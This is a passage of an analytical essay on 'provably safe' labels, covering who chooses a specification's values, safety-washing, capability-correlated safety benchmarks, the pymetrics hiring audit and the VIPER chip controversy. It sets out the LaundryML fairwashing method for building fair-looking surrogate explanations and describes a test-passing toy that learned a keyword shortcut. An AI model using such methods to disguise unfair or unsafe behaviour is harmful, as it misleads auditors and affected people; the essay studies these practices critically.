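Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made a related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to much of public life, including hospitals and universities. Power argued that auditors often checked whether an organisation had systems for controlling its work, instead of checking the work, and that the mere fact of an audit reassured outsiders. A patient who hears that a hospital passed its audit, like a parent who hears about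 a proof, knows that somebody carefully checked something but has only a vague idea of what it was.

The evidence for Power's thesis is weaker than its fame might suggest. In *The audit society - second thoughts* (2000), Power acknowledged that many of the claims needed more empirical support, and that nobody had yet shown that the growth of auditing extended beyond Britain. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses the criticism that the book tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means collecting cases where auditing had the suspected effect. Such cases cannot show how often auditing has no such effect. Defending premise 3 by listing labels that had silenced critics would be the same mistake.

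Porter's history also contains the best evidence against premise 3. Once the law required the Corps to publish benefits and costs, its opponents attacked the figures. Electricity companies complained that it had exaggerated the value of power from public dams by ignoring how demand varies over the day. Railways disputed its forecasts of canal freight. At hearings in Congress, they made the Corps explain its sampling methods and its assumptions about interest rates. The fiercest dispute was over a dam on the Kings River in California, which the Bureau of Reclamation also wanted to build. A presidential directive gave the dam to the Bureau if irrigation would bring more benefit, and to the Corps if flood control would. The two agencies measured benefits differently, and their methods favoured different answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight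 lasted more than a decade.

Here a numerical standard led to more questions, as defenders of formal specifications would predict. But the questions came mostly from companies and agencies with money at stake and staff who could do the calculations. These opponents won few of their disputes, although they made it much harder for the Corps to rely on its own discretion. To prevent more such disputes, officials adopted uniform methods and recruited academic economists to apply them. The same standard may therefore prompt questions while it is new and discourage them once it is established. If so, premise 3 is more plausible for an established label than for a new one.

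A simpler objection is that people might not ask who set a system's limits even without the label, just as hardly anyone asks who decided the following distance that driving instructors teach. This seems right about most passengers. It is less convincing about journalists and licensing officials, whose job is to ask, and the premise that the label reduces such questions probably matters most for them. To test that premise, researchers would need to compare similar systems with and without a label, and count the questions in council minutes and news reports about who set the limits. They would need to count general safety questions separately, because a label could increase those while reducing questions about that choice.

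### Trusting a fact and accepting a chooser

The taxi company asks the town for two kinds of trust. It asks people to believe that a taxi will keep its distance, a factual claim that a competent engineer or a sound proof gives them good reason to believe. It also asks them to accept the distance the company chose, and expertise in brakes doesn't obviously entitle anyone to that acceptance.

David Estlund calls the confusion of expertise with authority the expert/boss fallacy. *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), his contribution to an online debate at Cato Unbound, compares it to arguing that because I am right about what the law should be, I should rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) notes that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from medical skill. Most people have never consented to a government, so political authority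 needs some other basis. Estlund thinks expertise can't provide it unless every reasonable point of view could accept the claim to expertise. Objections from people who are vicious or irrational do not count. By this standard, engineers' claims about braking would probably pass, but a claim to know how many minutes of other people's time a child's safety is worth would not, because reasonable people could doubt that anyone is an expert on it.

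The philosopher Seth Lazar applies the distinction to AI. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) asks what people who use AI to exercise power over others use it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to be using it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, phone apps that record close contacts worked well only through a protocol that Apple and Google had designed. Health authorities might have wanted a central record to help their contact tracers, at the expense of some privacy, but the companies chose a decentralised design that ruled this out. Lazar argues that the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries, and leaves aside whether the companies weighed privacy against public health correctly. Lazar also thinks that people who work on making language models "safe" tend to consider only what power is used for. In a related lecture, *Governing the Algorithmic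 City* (2024), Lazar complains that the most powerful AI systems "offer us no guarantees", and asks on what basis AI companies consider themselves democratically authorised to build them. A proof might supply a guarantee, but it wouldn't show that the companies had democratic authorisation.

Premise 4 has serious opponents. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose views Estlund was criticising, replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a far more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". His reply is somewhat persuasive when the experts do know best, but it is hard to show that anyone knows best about a value choice, so the reply is stronger for the factual parts of a specification.

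Another objection is that companies make value choices in every product, even a toaster, without needing a public vote, because buyers authorise the choices by buying. That covers the taxi's passengers reasonably well, as long as they have alternatives, but it doesn't cover the children on the pavement or the driver in front. A legislature may also have given the decision to a regulator, who then approved the company's figures. Premise 4 would then be false on many views of authority, even if the regulator met only the company. Some specifications also contain no contested choice. Nobody needs to authorise the rule that a lift should stay still while its doors are open, although the same can't be said of the exception that lets it creep the last few centimetres.

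So the premise has to be argued separately for each specification. Relevant evidence includes who drafted it, what authority the law gave them, whom they consulted, and whether anyone affected could have changed the result. How much consultation is enough is a moral question that this evidence cannot settle.

### Four cases

If the taxi company wrote its specification alone but chose the speeds and distances that parents would choose after studying them, there would be a good reason to accept it. But the parents have never heard that reason. They accept the specification because of the word "provably", so their acceptance is unearned. This becomes a practical risk if the company later shortens the gap from 83 metres to 42 to save time, because the theorem remains true, the advertisement stays the same, and the parents still accept the specification.

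Whether the company had the right to choose is a separate question, and philosophers would disagree about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls held that just political institutions are necessarily legitimate, which Pettit denies. A follower of Pettit would object to the company's position however good its figures were. A follower of Raz might accept it if people did better under the company's choices. But showing that they did would require the taxis' record on the streets and an argument about what counts as doing better, and the proof provides neither.

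Now suppose that the town council sets the figures after open hearings and a fair vote, but wrongly assumes that nobody will run out from behind a parked car faster than an adult walks. Estlund's comparison with juries suggests that the decision can still bind people. When a jury convicts an innocent person after a proper trial, the jailer still has a duty, within limits, not to free the prisoner. The verdict has this force partly because trials tend to reach the truth. A coin toss would be just as fair but would have no such authority. The council's choice is therefore legitimate if the hearings gave it a decent chance of choosing well, which is doubtful if nobody there understood the figures.

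In this case the council has earned its right to choose, but the label also gives it an undeserved reputation for having chosen well. Voters can correct a bad decision only if they recognise it as one. Selbst and colleagues make a similar point about fairness, whose meaning shifts as laws and attitudes change. A label that makes last year's vote look like a mathematical result could keep a mistake in force for longer without anyone breaking a rule.

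The company might instead choose the specification itself, publish all forty pages, and find that nobody reads them. On Lazar's account of equality, people can stand as equals if they have an equal opportunity to shape the terms on which they live, whether or not they use it, although collective self-government needs enough people to take part. Publishing a document gives people an opportunity to read it, but not necessarily to change it. If the forty pages are in formal logic and the company accepts no objections, the residents' silence means very little, and any legitimacy the company draws from it is unearned.

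Suppose, though, that the council also prints a one-page summary with the distances in metres, holds a meeting and promises to change the figures if people ask, but nobody comes. If residents were busy with other things, their acceptance seems as well founded as it is for most local decisions. But the label still lends unearned legitimacy if they stayed at home because "provably safe" made them think there was nothing left to decide. The council can't tell the reason from attendance alone, so it would have to ask people why they didn't come.

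Finally, a firm might sell carmakers a braking controller labelled "provably safe", with the specification attached. If only engineers see the label, and they read the specification before buying, Premise 1 is false for them and the argument does not apply. They use the label as an abbreviation, and if they accept the specification, they do so because they have assessed the figures themselves. The exception would be rhetorical closure, where they had grown so used to one specification that they no longer saw any choice in it.

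Passengers and pedestrians bear risks that a carmaker's engineers accepted for them, perhaps without authorisation from anyone entitled to give it. That is a real objection to the legitimacy of the engineers' choice, but not to the label, since the public never saw one. If the carmaker starts to print "provably safe" on its cars, the public will have no more say than before, but the choice may look as if it needs no defence.

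### What a proof adds to a tested claim

The argument may seem to apply to any safety claim. If a company advertised that its taxis had driven a million miles without human intervention, somebody would still have decided which roads to use, what counted as an intervention and how many failures were acceptable. Most people would not read the test report either.

Test results also rest on assumptions, sometimes worse ones. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude from a million miles without a failure that an automated taxi's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is weak evidence even on the same roads, since a taxi that averages exactly one failure per million miles has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without one. They add that the result might stop applying because people may drive more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them. Stanovsky,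 Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that AI tests lack the kind of theory that supports crash tests. If a car withstands a crash at 50 km/h, physics gives a reason to expect it to withstand slower ones, but there is no comparable theory for deep learning, the method behind modern AI. They imagine a talking toy that passes a test of refusing dangerous requests because every dangerous request in the test contained the word "help". It might then give bomb-making instructions to a child who left that word out.

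A proof therefore gives people better grounds for believing that a system meets its specification, and for that belief they are right to trust it more. The earlier arithmetic suggests that the extra risk could be small. Someone who mistakes conformance for safety believes c when they should believe c × q, so the size of the error is

c × (1 − q).

When q is 0.6, thorough testing that raises c to 0.9 allows an error of 36 percentage points, and a proof that raises c to 0.99 allows an error of about 40. If people make this mistake equally often with both kinds of claim, the objection is nearly right, and the argument applies to safety labels in general.

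A proof adds a distinct danger only if the word "proved" makes the mistake more common. There are some reasons to suspect it does. People can always ask whether the company tested enough, and that argument leads quickly to who designed the tests and what they counted as a pass. But if they ask whether a proof is correct, someone can run the checker and give a final answer, and the conversation may end there. People also associate "proved" with mathematics, where a proof does settle the matter. On the other hand, "provably" may strike many people as jargon and have less effect on them than a million miles of testing. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same taxi with the same specification, labelled "tested" for one group and "proved" for the other, and counting how many people in each ask who chose the 42 metres.

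## Safety-washing, fairwashing and true claims that mislead

Critics of AI companies use *safety-washing* to mean misleading people into thinking that a product, practice or company is safer than it is, or cares more about safety than it does. Someone worried about the taxi advertisement may well call it safety-washing, but the same worry applies even if the company has a correct proof, believes its advertisement and so has misrepresented nothing.

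### Towels, eggs and safety teams

The forum post *Beware safety-washing* explains safety-washing through two older practices. In *greenwashing*, a company overstates how environmentally friendly it is. For example, hotels asked guests to reuse their towels to help the planet, which also saved the hotels money on laundry. In *humanewashing*, a company overstates how well it treats farm animals. A carton of "all natural" eggs may show a rustic farm when the hens live in industrial conditions. In a survey by a food marketing firm, over half of consumers said such claims made them more inclined to buy.

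An AI company has similar options. It can start a safety team, feature it in the media and give it little power, or call its chatbot "safe" when it means that the chatbot avoids hateful remarks. It can also concentrate on whichever approach to safety suits it best. This last option is closest to the worry about proofs, since it resembles picking an easy specification.

Two of the harms the post describes can happen without anyone lying. People who feel secure take fewer precautions, and a company that already has public approval has less reason to improve. A true label on a weak specification could cause both. The post suggests outside standards, such as the Certified Humane food label, as a remedy, but warns that companies might game them.

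Outside standards can also fail because somebody cheats. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology recalls the Peanut Corporation of America, which sold peanuts contaminated with salmonella despite a certification system. When tests came back positive, the chief executive had staff repeat them until one was negative. Nine people died, and a court sentenced him to 28 years in prison. Dobbe's complaint about the 2023 summit would be harder to prosecute. He objects that world leaders lent their legitimacy to an agenda about future AI systems, while many of the people harmed by existing systems were not invited.

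### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A company can also mislead with an accurate test score. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined the standard tests, or *benchmarks*, that developers use to show that a language model is safe. They suspected that many of these tests mostly measure how capable a model is. If so, a company could train a larger model, get higher safety scores and present them as progress on safety.

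They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They gave each model a single capability score, using the weighted combination of results that varied most across the models, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the total variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking, which is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed.

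| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
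| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. For comparison, the ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

Measures of calibration show how this can happen without anyone intending it. A model is *calibrated* if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. Developers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and what happened, where lower is better. If a model states confidence c and is right with probability p, its expected score is

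(p − c)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and assigns 60 per cent confidence to every answer scores 0.24, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time and assigns 90 per cent confidence scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the second scores better only because it is right more often. Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at about 0.96, while a measure built on the first term alone correlated at 0.20.

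Ren and colleagues recommend that developers claim safety progress only when safety improves by more than general ability would explain. That seems sound, but a benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate strongly with general ability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are safer in that respect, whatever caused the improvement. The 26 models also ranged from very small to large, which probably strengthened the correlations. Among models of similar ability, the same benchmarks might show which developers had worked harder on safety.

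All of these models are now far behind the best ones, so the figures are out of date. Some of the same researchers later built *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy by comparing a model's answers under pressure with its answers without pressure. In its tests, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

### Accusations in 2026 and the companies' replies

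In autumn 2026 such accusations reached regulators and courts. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) criticised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called on the industry to slow down. Legum found the proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own models.

Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In October, Anthropic gave this kind of access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026), METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic decides what falls into the categories that it may redact. This partly answers doubts about openness, but it doesn't address the complaint about pace. Uljan Sharka, who runs Domyn, a European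 competitor of OpenAI and Anthropic, has accused both companies of lying about safety, as reported in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026).

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays an ABC News report that the inquiry covers allegations of unfair or deceptive acts. Neither company had an immediate reply. Two weeks later, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026) reported that the FTC had subpoenaed both companies.

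On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer-protection laws. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, complained that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to commit suicide. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it would keep adding safeguards. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) adds that OpenAI requires a parent's permission for users under 18 and works with outside experts who review its policies.

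No court has ruled on these claims, and none of them involves a proof. Neely points out that the states' case rests more on what OpenAI told people about ChatGPT than on whether the model is dangerous. The two sides may mean different things by "safe", since OpenAI describes its precautions and Iowa describes what it says happened to users.

### How to build a fair-looking explanation

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines the term as promoting the false perception that a machine-learning model respects some ethical values, and shows how to do it systematically. In its hypothetical example, a company keeps its model secret and rejected applicants demand an explanation. The company can answer with a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the secret one. Many surrogates imitate it about equally well, so the company can search for one that looks fair.

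Suppose a bank's secret model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The bank finds a simple set of rules that turns down 10 of the approved men and accepts 10 of the rejected women, but otherwise agrees with the model. The rules match the model on 180 of 200 applicants, so the bank can truthfully say that they reproduce 90 per cent of its decisions. They also approve exactly half of each group. In general, with two groups of equal size, a surrogate that matches a share f of the decisions can hide a gap in approval rates of up to

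2 × (1 − f).

Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program called LaundryML to automate the search. It looks through short lists of if-then rules for those that minimise

(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × length,

where error is the share of decisions on which the list and the secret model differ, and unfairness is the gap between the groups' rates of favourable outcomes. The number β sets how much looking fair matters, and λ penalises long lists. The program produces 50 lists for each setting, and the company picks the most convenient one.

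They tried this on American census data with a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Its gap between men and women was 0.13, and one rule list matched 91 per cent of its predictions with a gap of 0.058. On data about reoffending in Florida, they cut the racial gap from 0.17 to 0.08, but the rules matched only 75 per cent of predictions, which ought to make an auditor suspicious. Explaining one decision at a time was easier. For each of 2,634 women the census model put in the lower-earning class, the program found rules that gave the same result and had no gap among similar people.

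A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), found that such explanations can hold up for people outside the group they were built for. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when auditors can see a model's predictions, as long as they rely on explanations produced afterwards and don't inspect the model. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes several ways a company could doctor the data it gives auditors, and statistical tests that could detect this.

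### The pymetrics audit

Auditors who read a system's code don't have to trust an explanation of it. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes such an audit of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. An employer's successful staff play the same games, and a model learns to pick applicants who play as they do. The company promised that every model obeyed the *four-fifths rule*, an American guideline for hiring tests under which each group's pass rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's.

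In summer 2020, the auditors confirmed that the code calculated this ratio correctly for two sexes and five racial and ethnic categories, and that the models didn't use race or sex as inputs. They tried and failed to get a biased model past the tests by feeding in manipulated data about employees. The software didn't prevent data scientists from skipping the tests, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a colleague made it likely that someone would notice. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed.

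They had agreed beforehand not to question pymetrics' choice of the four-fifths rule or its list of groups. They didn't examine whether the games predict performance at work, or how pymetrics tested its models on real applicants after deployment. They also left out combinations of groups, such as Black women, and this can matter. Suppose an employer passes 50 of 100 White men, 60 of 100 White women, 60 of 100 Black men and 40 of 100 Black women. Women pass at 91 per cent of the men's rate, and Black applicants at 91 per cent of the White applicants' rate, but Black women pass at only two-thirds of the rate of White women or Black men.

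pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. The auditors argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, many people could not afford to do them. They received the money before they delivered their findings, kept the final say over the results and posted the contract and budget online.

Leaving the rule alone can reasonably be defended. Federal agencies proposed it, so pymetrics had better authority for its value choice than most companies could claim. Wilson and colleagues add that choosing a less accurate model to protect groups the regulators don't recognise could have created grounds for a legal dispute. But the agencies use the ratio to decide which differences deserve a closer look, and a company that presents it as the meaning of "fair" goes beyond that use. Brookings' *Auditing employment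 algorithms for discrimination*, which examined early audits of hiring systems, concluded that auditing "will not produce accountability on its own" and called for standards with regulatory oversight.

### A pass overall and a failure job by job

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) later obtained records of about four million applications that pymetrics had screened between 2018 and 2022. Overall, its models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants. The ratio of these rates is 90 per cent, above the rule's 80 per cent threshold. But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and in 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 80 per cent by a statistically significant margin. About a quarter of all applications from Black candidates went to such positions.

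An invented employer with two jobs shows how both results can be true:

| Job | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 240 of 400 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 100% |
| Analyst | 200 of 400 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 70% |
| Both together | 440 of 800 (55%) | 155 of 300 (52%) | 94% |

Bommasani and colleagues count a low ratio only if chance is an unlikely explanation. With s₁ and s₂ for the two pass rates, n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of applicants, and p for the pass rate of both groups combined, they calculate

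z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

and require z to be at least 1.96. For the analyst job z is 2.7, so the employer has a problem. If only 20 Black applicants had applied and 7 had passed, the ratio would still be 70 per cent, but z would be 1.3 and the difference would not count. This protects employers from false alarms at the expense of applicants from small groups, which is a value choice.

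Measuring passes instead of rejections is also a value choice. If 90 per cent of White applicants and 75 per cent of Black applicants pass, the ratio of their pass rates is 83 per cent, so the employer satisfies the four-fifths rule. But Black applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected.

The records don't show that the audit was wrong. Wilson and colleagues had checked the tests that pymetrics ran on a reference group before deployment, and warned that this group might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job. They thought the company's later tests on real applicants were a reasonable way to catch any difference, but they had not audited those tests.

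pymetrics (2023) gave customers a simpler account in a marketing paper, which said that the company proactively debiased each of its algorithms and compared an AI audit to the safety tests of a new car. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, an article in the trade press, describes employers who asked whether a tool had been audited, got a report and asked nothing further. The article doesn't count these employers, but their behavior matches what the third premise of the argument about labels predicts.

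### Proving fairness without revealing the model

pymetrics let outsiders read its code under a confidentiality agreement, which many companies would refuse to do. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method for convincing others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) applied it to neural networks in *FairProof*. A lender, for example, first publishes a *commitment*, a kind of digital seal that fixes its model without disclosing it. With each decision, the applicant receives a certificate, and a proof that the sealed model made the decision and that the certificate is correct. The lender therefore can't describe a fair model to applicants who check their proofs while using an unfair one on them.

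The certificate is a number, ε. Let f(x) be the decision on applicant x, and let d(x, x′) measure how much two applicants differ, ignoring protected characteristics such as race and sex. The proof guarantees that

if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x).

In other words, anyone similar enough to the applicant would have had the same answer, whatever their race or sex.

The cryptography does not determine what "similar enough" should mean. Someone has to decide how much a difference in postcode counts compared with a difference in income, which characteristics to protect, and how large ε has to be. If postcode counts heavily, two people with equal incomes on opposite sides of a town are far apart by this measure, so the model can refuse everyone in a neighbourhood where most residents belong to a minority and still earn good certificates. A lender that refuses everybody earns a perfect certificate,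 because it treats all applicants alike.

*FairZK* (2025), a later system, proves limits on the gap between groups and can handle a model with 47 million parameters. It uses the model's parameters and summary figures about the applicants, so it doesn't depend on a particular test dataset. Somebody still has to supply those figures and decide how large a gap is acceptable.

Such systems are an advance against fairwashing because they make it very hard to lie about what a model does. If the lender also publishes its distance measure and its list of protected characteristics, critics can dispute those choices. But most applicants will not learn that the proof depends on disputable choices if the lender publishes only the label "cryptographically proven fair".

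### IntelliVision and the reach of the law

IntelliVision, a Californian company, sold face-recognition software that it described as free of gender and racial bias. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had no adequate evidence for this claim. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the software's error rates had differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision had also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The company settled and accepted an order that forbids it to misrepresent the software's accuracy or its performance across groups, and requires reliable testing to support any such claim.

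As the FTC described it, this was a case of washing. Suppose instead that a company proves its software makes false matches at the same rate for every group and advertises it as "certified unbiased". The claim is true under one definition of bias, but the software might still fail to recognise women more often than men.

Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, wrote in a separate statement on IntelliVision that "bias" has several meanings and that the FTC was not declaring equal error rates to be the right one. But because IntelliVision had not defined the word, it had to be able to support every reasonable interpretation.

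Older rules also cover true claims that mislead. Under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. European Union law on unfair commercial practices expressly covers advertisements whose overall presentation misleads, even if the information in them is correct. A correct proof would therefore be no defence if passengers reasonably took "provably safe" to mean that the taxi would never hit anyone, although a regulator might need a survey to show that they did.

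It is less clear whether these laws cover a mistaken belief about who made the value choices. If an advertisement implies that the town set the taxis' following distance when the company did, that is a false statement of fact and the ordinary rules apply. But people may assume that mathematics settled the distance without the advertisement implying it. The company could reply that it never suggested this, and that the assumption doesn't affect whether anyone books a taxi. A regulator also could not show that 42 metres is the wrong distance in the way that tests can show unequal error rates.

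These laws also protect people mainly as customers, but the parents at the school gate may never book a taxi, and the councillors who license the fleet decide on behalf of the town.

Enforcement might push companies towards true labels of this kind. Neely warns that safety marketing now exposes companies to consumer-protection claims, and Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, argues that the FTC's investigation could turn voluntary safety statements into evidence. A lawyer might advise the taxi company to replace "safe" with something it can prove, such as "verified to keep a safe distance". That would be better than a false claim, but passengers would still need the advertisement to state the figure and who chose it.

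## Earlier products sold as proved

In the late 1980s, the British Ministry of Defence and its commercial partners sold a computer chip, VIPER (verifiable integrated processor for enhanced reliability), as mathematically proved. Three researchers at the Ministry's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE) had designed it for uses such as aircraft controls and nuclear power stations. They kept it simple enough for formal analysis and made it stop whenever it detected an error. One advertisement promised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it".

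This was a claim of conformance, and a modest one compared with "provably safe". It was also premature.

### Four descriptions of one chip

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie tells the story in *Knowing Machines*. A direct proof that the circuit met its specification was beyond the methods of the time, so the team described VIPER at four levels and tried to link them:

- Level A, the top specification, gives the change that each instruction should make to the memory and the registers (small stores inside the chip).
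- Level B, the major-state machine, breaks each instruction into steps, such as fetching it and then carrying it out.
- Level C, the block model, is a diagram of the main components, with a statement of what each one computes.
- Level D is the design of the logic gates, from which manufacturers make the chip.

If each level correctly implements the one above it, the gates meet the top specification. Two specialist accounts show how much of this chain existed. One is *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* by Avra Cohn of Cambridge University, who worked on the upper links under contract to RSRE. The other is Brock and Hunt's *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991), which NASA commissioned.

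| Link | What the researchers did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | A hand proof, then a computer-checked one | Nothing, once they had corrected level B |
| A to C | Worked out by computer what each instruction does at level C | The comparison with level A |
| C to D | Simulated more than 6,000 input patterns | A proof that the patterns cover every case |
| D to the chip | Tested chips, and used more than one manufacturer | No proof is possible |

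John Cullyer, who led the VIPER team, proved the link between levels A and B by hand in three weeks. Cohn then spent six months redoing the proof with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of an argument. Her proof took more than a million steps. She found that Cullyer's proof could not have been right, because level B contained mistakes. In one, the chip checked the legality of the previous instruction instead of the one it had just fetched.

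The link between levels A and B is the only one that Brock and Hunt accepted as formally proved, and Cohn thought it didn't ensure very much. Both levels use the same expression for the arithmetic unit, and the proof never depends on what that expression computes, so it would also have succeeded for a chip that added wrongly.

Cohn next tried to link A directly to C, where the arithmetic does matter. She worked out the effect of every instruction at level C, but did not show that the effects match level A. When adding, for example, level A keeps the lowest 32 bits of a 34-bit result, and level C keeps the lowest 32 bits of a 33-bit one. The two should agree, since the extra bits are the highest ones, but nobody proved it, and other cases were much less clear. She stopped in 1988 because finishing would have taken a lot more work for little research interest. The designers looked through her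 results and saw no obvious errors.

RSRE used a method it called intelligent exhaustion for the link from C to D. For example, a 32-input AND gate, whose output is high only if every input is high, has over four billion input combinations, but 33 simulations cover them all. In 32 of the simulations, a different input is low each time and the simulator treats the others as unknown. In the last, every input is high. The method is as good as a proof if the patterns cover every case, but RSRE never showed that its 6,000 patterns did. It also fails for adders, where nearly every input matters. Two 32-bit numbers have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take almost 600 years to check at a billion a second. RSRE therefore checked the arithmetic unit in four-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole.

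### What the top specification left out

An operator can reset VIPER from outside, and the chip stops if the memory takes too long to respond. Level A covers neither case. To analyse level C, Cohn had to assume that no reset or time-out happened while the chip was carrying out an instruction. She pointed out that even a complete proof would therefore not have ruled out a chip that reset itself wrongly.

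Brock and Hunt also found that Level A describes addition as an operation on strings of 32 bits and never relates those strings to positive and negative whole numbers. A programmer could not use it to prove that the chip adds two numbers correctly or that it stops when the sum is too large to store, though RSRE's informal description promised both.

RSRE knew that level A left out resets and time-outs. Including them would have required a notion of time, and the researchers were not confident about extending their method that far. So level A omitted several features that mattered for safety because they were hard to formalise, not because anyone had judged them unimportant. A reader who saw only the word "proof" could not have known they were missing.

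### The advertisements and the lawsuit

Cohn published an objection to the advertisements. She wrote that one advertisement's claim that the gate-level design "has been proven to conform" to the specification could be called false, because to her knowledge nobody had formally proved anything at or near that level. She asked that anyone who calls a system verified also state the levels, the assumptions and the features left out, and wrote that the word "must under no circumstances be allowed to confer a false sense of security".

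RSRE's account, from the end of 1986, opened with the claim of proof but made clear that part of the chain was still unfinished. According to MacKenzie, the technical press then reported that VIPER was mathematically free of design faults. That is a stronger claim than conformance to a specification, which can itself contain faults. Cohn had found minor faults in level A, which the designers quickly repaired.

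Brock and Hunt concluded that there was "not sufficient evidence" for the claim of proof, and that VIPER had been extensively simulated and informally checked but not formally verified. Their firm, Computational Logic, was arguably a rival, since it was developing its own verified processor. But Cullyer wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margin of a draft he received. John Kershaw, who led the project by then, wrote a foreword to the final version. He was confident that the chip was correct, but accepted that strict mathematics does not justify claiming a proof of any physical device.

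By then, other companies had made plans that relied on the claim. Teknis, an Australian firm, was developing railway signals with VIPER. *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990) relays a July 1990 Computer Weekly report that Teknis was threatening legal action. Charter Technologies, a small English firm, had a licence to sell VIPER's software tools. RSRE had received Cohn's critical report in May 1988, but Charter said that it did not see the report until mid-1989. The Ministry replied that the matter was one of "interpretation of the words".

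In January 1991 Charter issued a writ against the Ministry for negligent misrepresentation, alleging that nobody had proved the design and that the firm had wasted its money as a result. The Ministry denied this and required Charter to put up £75,000 as security for the Ministry's legal costs. Charter stopped trading in May and dropped the case, according to an article in The Independent that the RISKS Digest (1991) reprinted. Its managing director blamed the losses on VIPER and on the Ministry's refusal to renew unrelated contracts. Besides the problems with the proof, MacKenzie writes, the chip was too slow and simple for many uses, and customers preferred processors whose faults they already knew.

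The Ministry's expectations had also fallen. In April 1988 a minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER to be in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1988). In May 1991 another minister said that none of the Ministry's safety-critical systems used it and that nobody had found an error in the design. He described the argument about proof as a debate "among theoreticians" (Hansard, 1991).

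If the case had come to court, a judge might have had to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. In *The fangs of the VIPER* (1991), MacKenzie took the controversy as a sign of fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. Mathematicians rarely write fully formal proofs, which is a fair reply to criticism of some links, such as RSRE's informal translation from one design language to another. But it doesn't justify the steps that nobody had carried out in any form, such as Cohn's unfinished comparison.

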